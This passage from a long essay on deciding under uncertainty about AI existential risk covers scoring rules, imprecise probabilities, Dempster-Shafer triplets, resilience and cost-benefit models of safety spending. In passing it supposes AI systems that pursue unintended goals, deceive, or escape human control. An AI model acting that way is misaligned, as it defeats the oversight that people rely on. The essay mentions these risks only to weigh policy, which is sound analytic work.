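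Even plentiful data can't give us a reliable estimate without the physics. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal recommends not taking this figure very seriously, because the pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls and has to be extended by another factor of ten million to reach extinction. If the trend line curved down even slightly, the chance could be 1,000 times lower.

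Forecasters of human extinction from AI don't even have a pattern to extend. They have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The official's example of extinct human species has the same defect. Theory doesn't provide a reliable estimate either. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it would perform about as many calculations as a human brain. Both the assumption and the figure for the brain are shaky, and neither bears on whether people would stay in control.

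Another advantage of asteroid estimates, as a reader replying on AI as Normal Technology points out, is that we can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to prevent it. AI has no such baseline, which is the trouble Christiano had with his no-effort condition. The reader's conclusion that probabilities are useless here goes too far. The official has to compare the world with the licensing law to the world without it, which doesn't require imagining a world without safety work.

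Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no event has a perfect reference class and that AI differs from other subjects only in degree. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, challenges them on this point using the example of nuclear escalation. Nuclear weapons have been used in one war, and there have been a handful of close calls. James Acton, who has written about this for Metaculus, compares forecasting nuclear use today to forecasting the 2024 US election from the results of elections before 1804. He still thinks people should try, partly because trying makes them ask what would raise or lower the odds.

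Their 2025 essay offers a possible answer by calling a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and research could settle the matter. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. By contrast, a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects the unpredictability of events, which measurement can't remove. Narayanan and Kapoor group catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend with disastrous results, with YR4. The arguments for it rest on assumptions that research might show to be false.

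*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's long reply to the essay, objects to setting a risk aside because it is speculative. The YR4 case supports the objection. The risk was speculative in this sense while astronomers were still measuring, but their 2% was usable because everyone accepted the measurements behind it. AI forecasters don't have measurements that everyone accepts, whether or not we call the risk speculative.

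### Scoring a forecaster who overstates rare dangers

A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory can still appeal to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill may not carry over from one subject to another. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't start preparing for aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the usual ways of scoring forecasts barely penalize exaggerating small risks.

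Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*. Two common scores are:

- the Brier score, which is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so lower is better
- the log score, which is ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, so closer to zero is better

Both are "proper" scores, meaning that a forecaster can expect to do best by stating the probability she believes.

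Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that he says 1% for anything less likely than that, even an event with a one in a million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to make about 100 million forecasts before there was a 95% chance that F had the better log score, and about a trillion before there was the same chance that F had the better Brier score.

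To see why, let G's floor be *ε* = 0.01. G scores worse than F only on events with a true probability below *ε*, which make up a fraction *ε* of the total. If such an event has true probability *q*, G's Brier score is worse by (*ε* − *q*)² on average. The average loss is *ε*²/3 over all values of *q* below the floor, and therefore *ε*³/3, or about 0.0000003, over all his forecasts. With the log score, he loses an average of about *ε*/4 on these events, or *ε*²/4 = 0.000025 over all his forecasts.

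Luck makes a much bigger difference. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over *N* forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*). For F's lead to stand out, this has to be much smaller than the lead, and so *N* has to grow with 1 divided by the square of the lead. That is 1/*ε*⁴ for the log score and 1/*ε*⁶ for the Brier score. With a floor of 1%, these are 100 million and a trillion. If G's floor were 0.1% instead, F would need 10,000 times as many forecasts with the log score and a million times as many with the Brier score. (These are only orders of magnitude. A fuller calculation gives about two billion and two trillion for the 1% floor.)

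Much of this depends on F and G forecasting *different* events. One of them may get a luckier set, and it takes an enormous number of forecasts for that luck to even out. If they answer the same questions, an unexpected outcome hurts both their scores, so most of the luck cancels out.

| Questions F and G answer | Forecasts each needs, log score | Forecasts each needs, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
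| Different sets, all probabilities | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same set, all probabilities | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| The same set, only events below 1% | 1,000 | 800 |

The last row is a calibration test. If G gives 1% to each of 1,000 such events, about five will happen, though his forecasts imply ten. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable". That is true of an overall score on ordinary questions, but a record on rare events can reveal it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that, which is good reason to think 1% is too high.

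The test gets harder as the probabilities get smaller. To reject a probability of one in 10,000 in the same way, we would need about 30,000 events, and few forecasters will ever answer that many questions. The more serious problem is that even such a long record would be about other rare events, not AI. A record on AI advances would be closer to the subject, as *A case for nuanced risk assessment* suggests, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting those advances carries over to forecasting extinction.

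### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also give several reasons to suspect that the published estimates are too high. One is that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then spend their careers among others who believe the same. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can easily conclude that it might do terrible harm. Another is that the forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. They add that among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause.

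The log score also penalizes mistakes unequally. Someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets a score of minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an unsure forecaster should choose a figure near the top of their range.

This is the weakest part of their argument. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance is equally likely to be one in a million, 0.1% or 10%. Her expected log score is highest if she states the mean of the three, about 3.4%. They acknowledge this in a footnote but suggest that the median, here 0.1%, may be closer to what we mean by her true belief. But the official needs the mean to calculate expected value.

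titotal describes another way of overstating risks, "humility bias". Imagine asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so he is too high by a factor of 700. People who won't go below a few percent on any subject they don't understand will exaggerate nearly every rare danger.

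But titotal also lists biases that work the other way. People tend to assume that the future will resemble the present, and they avoid information that might leave them feeling doomed. One of the essay's readers adds that we would normally expect AI researchers to be biased in favor of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive and decline to discuss them. They argue that only people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers.

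That is a reasonable rule for deciding who must prove what, much like the presumption of innocence, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high. To find that out, we would have to look for errors in both directions, and nobody has measured the size of any of these biases.

### Deciding without a number

The 2024 essay argues that nobody knows the risk, but also that governments should not restrict AI development, because such policies are unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. Several readers noticed the tension. One asks how anyone could be confident about this if the uncertainty is as deep as the essay claims. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* asks how much restrictions are supposed to increase the risk.

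The 2025 essay argues more carefully that every choice, including doing nothing, could help or do harm, by an uncertain amount, and that restrictions *might* make a catastrophe more likely by concentrating AI in a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that would help whether or not the danger is real. They also fear that if extinction is given a large enough negative value, it would outweigh everything else no matter how small its probability, as in Pascal's wager.

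Waiting for better evidence can also do harm. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, argues that governments can't wait until very powerful AI systems exist to start building the institutions to oversee them, because that work will take years. If the official votes no because she has no reliable number, the developers keep their freedom while everyone else remains exposed to whatever risk there is, so she would have to explain a no vote too.

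Governments also often act on expert opinion about rare events. One reader of the 2024 essay imagines learning that many national security experts put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons the following year at 5%. No sensible government would ignore that estimate just because the experts lacked a reference class. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that regulation is often appropriate in fields where nobody can fully quantify the risk. It adds that when a new technology brings a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, governments may be justified in choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Judging whether a risk is nontrivial still takes at least a rough idea of how likely it is.

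Narayanan and Kapoor haven't abandoned the 2024 argument. Their index page, *At a glance*, still lists the essay as foundational, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they announced a 2027 book on their wider framework. But in May 2026 they set out a more flexible standard in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They write that a policy needs a stronger justification if it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government, and that the justification must be stronger the more of these conditions apply.

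The licensing law does act on harm that hasn't happened, but a legislature would pass it in the ordinary way. Whether it restricts the wrong people depends on which harm the official fears. A developer is at most indirectly responsible if terrorists use its model to make a weapon, but it seems at least as responsible as anyone if the model itself escapes human control. So her law may need less justification than they would demand for an emergency order against open models. They don't say how much less, and deciding that seems to require considering how likely the harm is.

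Narayanan's case for ordinary policymaking also relies on a forecast. In a July 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he calls existential threats one of several "valid things to worry about" but expects AI's large effects to take decades, which would give governments time to respond. The AI Futures Project expects much faster change as AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. It is probably safe for the official to vote no and wait for better evidence if Narayanan is right, but that evidence may come too late for her to use if his critics are right.

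## The case for reporting ignorance as well as probability

When the official tells a skeptical developer that she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15%, he can't tell how much she knows. She would give the same figure if she had records of 1,000 civilizations that built advanced AI and 150 of them had ended in ruin. In fact, her evidence consists of some extinct human species and a few findings about deceptive AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep such a figure out of policy. Other critics would let her use it, but want her to report how much evidence supports it.

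The case for reporting ignorance relies on a distinction the economist John Maynard Keynes drew in 1921 between a probability and what he called the weight of the evidence behind it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but either way it adds to the weight. Alexander thinks we can ask about the weight separately. His opponents think it should sometimes change what people choose, which it can't do if people simply maximize expected value with a single probability.

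### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. You choose between bets 1 and 2, then between bets 3 and 4, and then draw one marble at random.

| Bet | Pays $100 if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 |
| 2 | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| 4 | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

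Many people choose bets 1 and 4, whose chances they know. No single set of probabilities for the colors can explain both choices. Someone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 should think red more likely than blue. Bets 3 and 4 both win on yellow, so they differ only in whether red or blue also wins, and someone who prefers bet 4 should think blue more likely than red.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people choose bets 1 and 4 deliberately and don't want to change their choices. He was challenging Savage's proof that anyone whose choices are consistent acts as if they had a single set of probabilities. If these people are reasonable, Savage's rules for consistent choice are too strict.

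People who choose this way may just suspect a trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes Al-Najjar and Weinstein's suggestion that people treat the bets like a stranger's offer and assume that whoever filled the urn can turn the unknown odds against them. Some experiments suggest that the pattern is rarer than most researchers assume. But whether these people are making a mistake matters more here than how many of them there are.

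### A committee of probabilities

In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce, three of the main defenders of imprecise probabilities, would all say that this evidence doesn't support any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste. A cleverer person with the same evidence shouldn't have an exact probability either. Weirich likewise says in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that further reflection can't make up for missing information.

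They represent such a belief with a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a number to every relevant claim and follows the rules of probability. We can think of the set as a committee whose members each have definite opinions. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3. The set contains more information than the ranges alone, because every member agrees that blue and yellow together have a probability of 2/3.

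The official could have done this with her reference classes instead of averaging them. If she gives each starting figure (1%, 2% and 20%) to a committee member and doubles the odds for each, she gets about 2%, 4% and 33%. The developer can see that the highest estimate is about 17 times the lowest, which the 15% didn't show.

She shouldn't admit every possible opinion to the committee, though. If its members start with every probability from 0 to 1, evidence that doubles the odds will raise every probability except 0 and 1, but the committee will still cover the whole range. Someone this ignorant could never learn anything about the question. A committee that starts with 1% to 50% can learn, because the same evidence will move it to about 2% to 67%. Walley answers that complete ignorance is a trivial state and that people should start close to it rather than in it.

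A committee also needs a way to reach decisions. Two of the best-known rules are:

- *Maximin*: for each option, find the lowest expected value that any member gives it, and choose the option for which this is highest.
- *The permissive rule*: any option is allowed if at least one member thinks it has the highest expected value.

Other rules compare how much the person might regret each option. Maximin explains the choices in Ellsberg's urn. The worst expected value is $33 for bet 1 and $0 for bet 2, and it is $67 for bet 4 and $33 for bet 3. The permissive rule allows those choices but also allows the opposite ones. Katie Steele therefore argues in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from “risk-averse” preferences* (2007) that an imprecise belief can make the choices permissible without explaining why anyone prefers them. Something else, such as a dislike of unknown odds, has to explain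 the preference.

The rules also differ on the licensing law. Its break-even probability is about 9.5%, so the members at 2% and 4% oppose it and the member at 33% supports it. Under the permissive rule, the official may vote either way. Under maximin, she should vote for the law, because its worst expected value is about 79, against 67 without it. Maximin in effect lets the most worried member decide, and that member would support the law even if it cut the value of a good future from 100 to 81. The official's original 15% would justify a cut only to about 92. Under maximin, whoever chooses the committee's members therefore has a great deal of influence over the law.

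### Two bets that are sure to pay

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person never has imprecise probabilities, even about the toothpaste. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a range from 10% to 80%. A bookmaker tells her that he will offer her two bets, one immediately after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
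- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever the weather. A person with a single probability will always take at least one of them, since A is worth taking if her probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. But some members of her committee are above 60% and others are below 40%, so the permissive rule lets her refuse A and then refuse B, which leaves her with nothing instead of a certain $5.

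A legislature could make the same mistake. It might reject a bill to fund an emergency agency, which would help only if AI is dangerous, and later reject a bill to speed up permits, which would help only if AI is safe, even though passing both would have left the country better off in either case.

Elga considers several ways of repairing the rule. The bettor could act as if her probability were the midpoint of her range, but then she would value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45. If the evidence is too vague to justify a probability of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could justify that exact price. She could instead narrow her range to 60–80% after refusing A, which would make her take B, but refusing A taught her nothing about the weather. Or she could treat refusing both bets as irrational, even though each refusal is allowed by itself. Elga replies that if the bettor cares only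 about money, her choice about B has the same consequences whether or not she was offered A first.

Maximin does better than Elga first thought. She can work out in advance what she will do about B. If she has taken A, adding B guarantees her $5 overall, while stopping risks an expected loss of $5, so she will take B. If she has refused A, taking B risks an expected loss of $7.50, so she will refuse it. Her decision about A is therefore a choice between $5 and nothing, and she takes both bets. Elga accepts this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* proves that under maximin she will take at least one of the bets whatever her range is, if she can foresee her own later reasoning and remembers what she chose. It also shows that the permissive rule can still let her refuse both.

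Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, disputes the part about foresight. She argues that people with imprecise probabilities bet unpredictably, so they can't count on taking B later. She thinks defenders may have an answer, though one with significant drawbacks.

Another problem with maximin, which Elga points out in his errata, is that it can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. The philosopher Roger White's painted coin shows how. Someone takes a claim that he knows to be true or false but you know nothing about. He writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He then paints over the coin so that you can see the writing but not which side is heads, tosses it, and offers you a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If you don't look at the coin, the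 chance of heads is 50% and the bet is worth $2.50. If you look and see the claim, the coin has landed heads only if the claim is true, and your probability for that ranges from 0 to 100%. The worst expected value of the bet is now a loss of $10, so you refuse it. You would also refuse if you saw the denial. Under maximin you should therefore pay up to $2.50 not to look. An official who followed the rule could, in principle, have a reason to pay not to see a safety report.

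Supporters of imprecise probabilities don't have to defend maximin. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, a rule may legitimately allow someone to refuse both bets. They add that if Elga's argument worked, it would also show that any two goods can be compared. A student who can't rank medicine against AI safety research may also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off, but few people would conclude that the student must be able to put an exact value on each career.

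This is a fair defense of imprecise beliefs, but Elga asked how to act on them. The available rules for doing so either let people throw away money or sometimes require them to avoid evidence. Neither fault is a decisive objection for an official casting a single vote, but imprecision hardly makes her decision easier.

### The die with three unseen faces

The official may only want to describe her evidence better. Lohn (2026) proposes a vocabulary for this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He asks readers to imagine that they are about to roll a six-sided die and care whether it lands on a star. They have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank.

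One of the three known faces has a star, so they might put the probability of a star at 1/3. But they have definite evidence for only one star among six faces, so their Belief in a star, as Lohn calls it, is 1/6. If all three unseen faces turned out to have stars, there would be four, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Lohn takes these terms from Dempster-Shafer theory, where Belief is the support the evidence gives a claim and Plausibility is one minus the support against it. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from their ignorance of the three unseen faces.

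He writes such a judgment as a triplet of support for catastrophe (C), support for no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. In ordinary probability, any weight not given to a claim goes to its negation, but here some of it can go to ignorance. Suppose an 80% reliable witness accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Our Belief that Mustard did it is 80%, but the 20% chance that the witness is unreliable isn't evidence that Mustard is innocent, because an unreliable witness can be right by accident.

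Lohn applies this to the group of worried experts in Karger's study who put existential risk by 2100 at 25%. To turn a triplet into a probability, he ignores I and divides C by C + N. Very different triplets can then give 25%:

- [0.25, 0.75, 0] gives 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) = 25%. The experts know everything relevant, and catastrophe has a Plausibility of only 25%.
- [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives 0.001/(0.001 + 0.003) = 25%. They have almost no evidence either way, and catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.7%.

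The skeptics in the study, at 0.1%, could have had the same Belief in catastrophe as the worried group. If the skeptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], the two groups would agree on the case *for* catastrophe but differ on the case against it and on how much they don't know. Lohn thinks the groups' arguments suggest that their Beliefs did differ, but nobody asked them for triplets. A follow-up question asking for triplets might reveal where the groups disagree.

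His conversion rule is less convincing. In the second triplet, it uses 0.4% of the relevant information to divide the other 99.6%. We could instead divide the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's rule | Probability if we split ignorance equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
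| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

Lohn thinks the last triplet is another that the worried experts might have had in mind. His rule can't be right here, because it implies that someone with a little evidence for catastrophe and none against should be certain that it will happen, even though they admit to being three-quarters ignorant.

### Combining two experts

Lohn also shows how to combine experts' estimates. Suppose two experts independently judge catastrophe, one with 15% confidence and the other with 20%. The combined estimate depends on how they assign the remaining 85% and 80%.

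If the remainder is ignorance, the two experts' triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Their combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.32. This is higher than either expert's Belief because each adds evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. The combined Plausibility is 1.

If the remainder is certainty of safety, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and they partly contradict each other. Multiplying their figures gives:

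- both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both support safety: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule throws out the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or about 0.04. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief is then 0.03, but Plausibility is 0.32. Yager's rule makes more sense if the experts contradict each other because neither knows much.

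In Lohn's third case, an analyst treats both experts as only 30% reliable. Their triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. These conflict much less, so the rules' different ways of handling conflict matter less.

| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of safety | Dempster | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Certainty of safety | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
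| Certainty of safety, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of safety, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.08 | 0.59 |

Dempster's rule combines the experts' 15% and 20% into 4%, the same answer that Bayes' rule gives here with a starting probability of 50%. The result is lower than either figure because, compared with 50%, both are evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had started from 10%, their figures would be evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' rule would combine them into about 28%. The triplets don't record the experts' starting probabilities.

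The independence assumption is also doubtful, since AI experts mostly read the same papers. Lohn recommends a kind of averaging for experts who share evidence. In his third case, this averaging gives a Belief of about 0.05.

Dempster's rule can produce stranger results when there are more than two outcomes, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose one expert gives a good future 99% and permanent disempowerment 1%, while another gives extinction 99% and disempowerment 1%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict between them and gives disempowerment a Belief of 100%, because it is the only outcome both experts support. Yager's rule assigns nearly everything to ignorance, which describes such strong disagreement much better.

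### What the official can do with a triplet

Lohn acknowledges that different rules can lead to "strange and varied outcomes", and that Belief and Plausibility are as much an attempt to "quantify the unknowable" as probability is. Experts have had more practice with probabilities, so their Beliefs might be less accurate than their probabilities. But their Beliefs might be more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable a witness is than whether the accusation is true. Nobody has tested which is more accurate for AI risk.

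Among other questions, he proposes asking what fraction of the information needed for the assessment an expert has. For the die, the answer is three faces out of six. The official doesn't know how much information she would need. Her evidence about deceptive models might be a tenth of it or a thousandth, and she would be much less ignorant if she could tell which.

Triplets are also harder than probabilities to check against a forecaster's record. A Belief of 0.1% with a Plausibility of 99.7% doesn't imply any particular frequency, so almost no record would count against it. High Plausibilities are easy to misread, too. Lohn thinks alarmingly high ones may lead governments to act more aggressively, but a claim can be 99.7% plausible in his sense simply because people know almost nothing about it, and a legislator may well mistake that figure for a 99.7% chance.

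The computer scientist Judea Pearl is a frequent critic of belief functions, the mathematics behind these terms. Lohn quotes him as granting that they suit the way people summarize what they have observed, but he has doubts about using them to make decisions. The official has the same difficulty. The licensing law is worth passing if the probability is above 9.5%, and she can't tell whether it is from a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%.

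Lohn mainly recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Those are good questions even if the answers come in words. The official could tell the developer more than a triplet would by saying that her case for catastrophe rests mostly on one loose analogy, and that her case against it is mainly that no earlier technology has ended humanity.

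### How far a number would move

People who prefer single probabilities can report ignorance by saying how much new evidence would change the number. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls a probability resilient if new evidence would change it little. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and a second coin, whose bias could be anything, has never been tossed. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. If each then lands heads, Laplace's rule raises the chance of heads on the following toss to about 50.5% for the first coin and 67% for the second, so the first coin's probability was much more resilient.

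Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, recommends keeping a best guess and stating its resilience, instead of replacing the guess with something vaguer. The official might say, "15%, but after a month of study I think there's a 60% chance I'd be at 5% and a 40% chance I'd be at 30%." Weighted by their chances, the possible later figures must average to her current 15%. Her colleagues can also check such statements against her later estimates, which they can't do with a triplet. If she repeatedly says that further study will barely move her estimate, and it keeps doubling, she has been overstating how much she knows.

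It also helps her decide whether to wait. If she has to vote today, her best option is to support the law, which has an expected value of about 87.9 on her scale. If she studies first, she will oppose the law if her probability ends at 5% and support it if it ends at 30%, which gives an expected value of 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80.75 = 89.3. The month of study is worth about 1.4 points if waiting does no harm. With a single probability, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, so she would have no reason to pay to avoid the report.

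Resilience won't satisfy everyone who chose bets 1 and 4 from Ellsberg's urn. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, resilience describes the difference between the coins but gives no reason to prefer betting on the familiar one. Someone who maximizes expected value should be indifferent between them, so anyone who would accept a lower expected value to get known odds needs a different decision rule.

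A probability can also be resilient without much evidence behind it. Elga asks whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. We should say 50%, and a census accurate to the nearest hundred wouldn't change that. Some questions about AI in 2100 may be similar, in that the official would learn little from ten more years of research and her number wouldn't change. She should therefore say what evidence she expects as well as how far it might move her number.

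## The case for policies that hold up across scenarios

The official puts the probability of catastrophe at 15%, and her skeptical colleague puts it at 0.015%. More research may never bring them closer together, and they will still have to vote. Some policy analysts would tell them to stop arguing about the probability and ask, for each policy, in which futures it fails and how likely those futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice. The official may then find that she doesn't need an exact number, because she would vote the same way at every probability she takes seriously.

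### A precaution that costs little

Suppose a government could make AI developers report serious malfunctions. The requirement imposes a burden of 2 in every scenario. If AI turns out to be dangerous, the requirement also cuts the loss from 100 to 60.

| Option | Loss if AI is safe | Loss if AI is dangerous | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | 2 | 62 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
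| No precaution | 0 | 100 | 0 | 38 | 38 |

An option's regret in a given world is how much worse it does there than the best available option. People who follow the *minimax regret* rule choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that option is the precaution, and they can choose it without assigning probabilities to the worlds.

Someone who maximizes expected value needs only a little more information. The precaution adds a certain loss of 2 and prevents a loss of 40 if AI is dangerous, so its break-even probability is 2/40, or 5%. A person who puts the chance of danger at 6% expects to lose 5.6 with the precaution and 6 without it. A person at 60% expects to lose 38 with it and 60 without it. They disagree by a factor of ten about the danger, but both should support the precaution. A person at 4% should oppose it, and so should the official's colleague. The decision therefore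 depends only on whether the chance is above or below 5%, and settling whether it is 6% or 60% would not change it.

The break-even probability is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. A precaution that costs 2 and prevents a loss of 40 has a break-even probability of 5%. If the loss in the dangerous world were 1,000 and the same precaution cut it to 600, it would prevent a loss of 400, and the break-even probability would fall to 0.5%.

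### When everyone's life is at stake

The Stanford economist Charles Jones does this kind of calculation in dollars in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response by cutting back on economic activity.

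People shouldn't spend the full $100,000 if the money would achieve little, so his model also includes how well the spending works. His baseline assumptions are:

- Without any spending, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and the danger comes once, ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- One full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- People care only about their own lives and not about future generations.

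The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best choice is to spend 8.3% of GDP a year.

Jones also gives the condition under which people should spend nothing, which implies a break-even probability of extinction of about 0.24%. At his baseline values, the first dollar is worth spending if 6.9 × 0.5 × 122 × *p* is greater than 1. In this formula, *p* is the chance of extinction, 6.9 (10 × ln 2) is the effectiveness of ten years of spending, 0.5 is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and 122 is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, after discounting. Karger's skeptics, who put existential risk by 2100 at 0.1%, should therefore spend nothing, and almost everyone else whose estimate is cited so far should spend something.

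That conclusion depends on how well the spending works. If it could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the break-even probability would rise to about 1.2%, and someone who puts the risk at 1% should also spend nothing. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, so the effectiveness figures are guesses, as is the 1%.

To allow for this, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. He drew the risk evenly from 0 to 2% and the removable share evenly from 0 to 100%, and also varied the effectiveness of spending, the value of a life and the time until the danger. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When he drew the risk from 0 to 10% instead, the average rose to 20.7%. These averages depend heavily on the ranges he chose, and Jones told Gilson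 (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. The official can make more use of his finding that spending nothing is best mostly when the risk is low *and* spending does little to reduce it, because she can concentrate on those two questions.

Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general, without appeal to the interests of distant generations.

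High stakes don't always favor caution, though, because AI might also bring enormous benefits. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone, and asked how much risk people should accept. He found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer.

A simplified calculation with the figures from his later paper shows why longer lives matter so much. If a person's 40 remaining years are worth 180 years of today's consumption, each year is worth 4.5 years of that consumption. Extra consumption matters less and less as people get richer, and in his formula even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year only to 5.5. A person should therefore accept at most an 18% chance of death (1 − 4.5/5.5) in exchange for unlimited wealth, but up to 50% in exchange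 for twice as many remaining years.

A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the possibility that the economy also grows without AI. This weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people would give up less by waiting.

### Robust decision making

The reporting requirement example involved only two possible worlds. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) describe robust decision making, a method for handling thousands of them, which they developed at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization. They define a robust strategy as one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, including when people with different values judge the results. They demonstrated the method by asking how the world economy could grow through the 21st century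 without ruining the environment.

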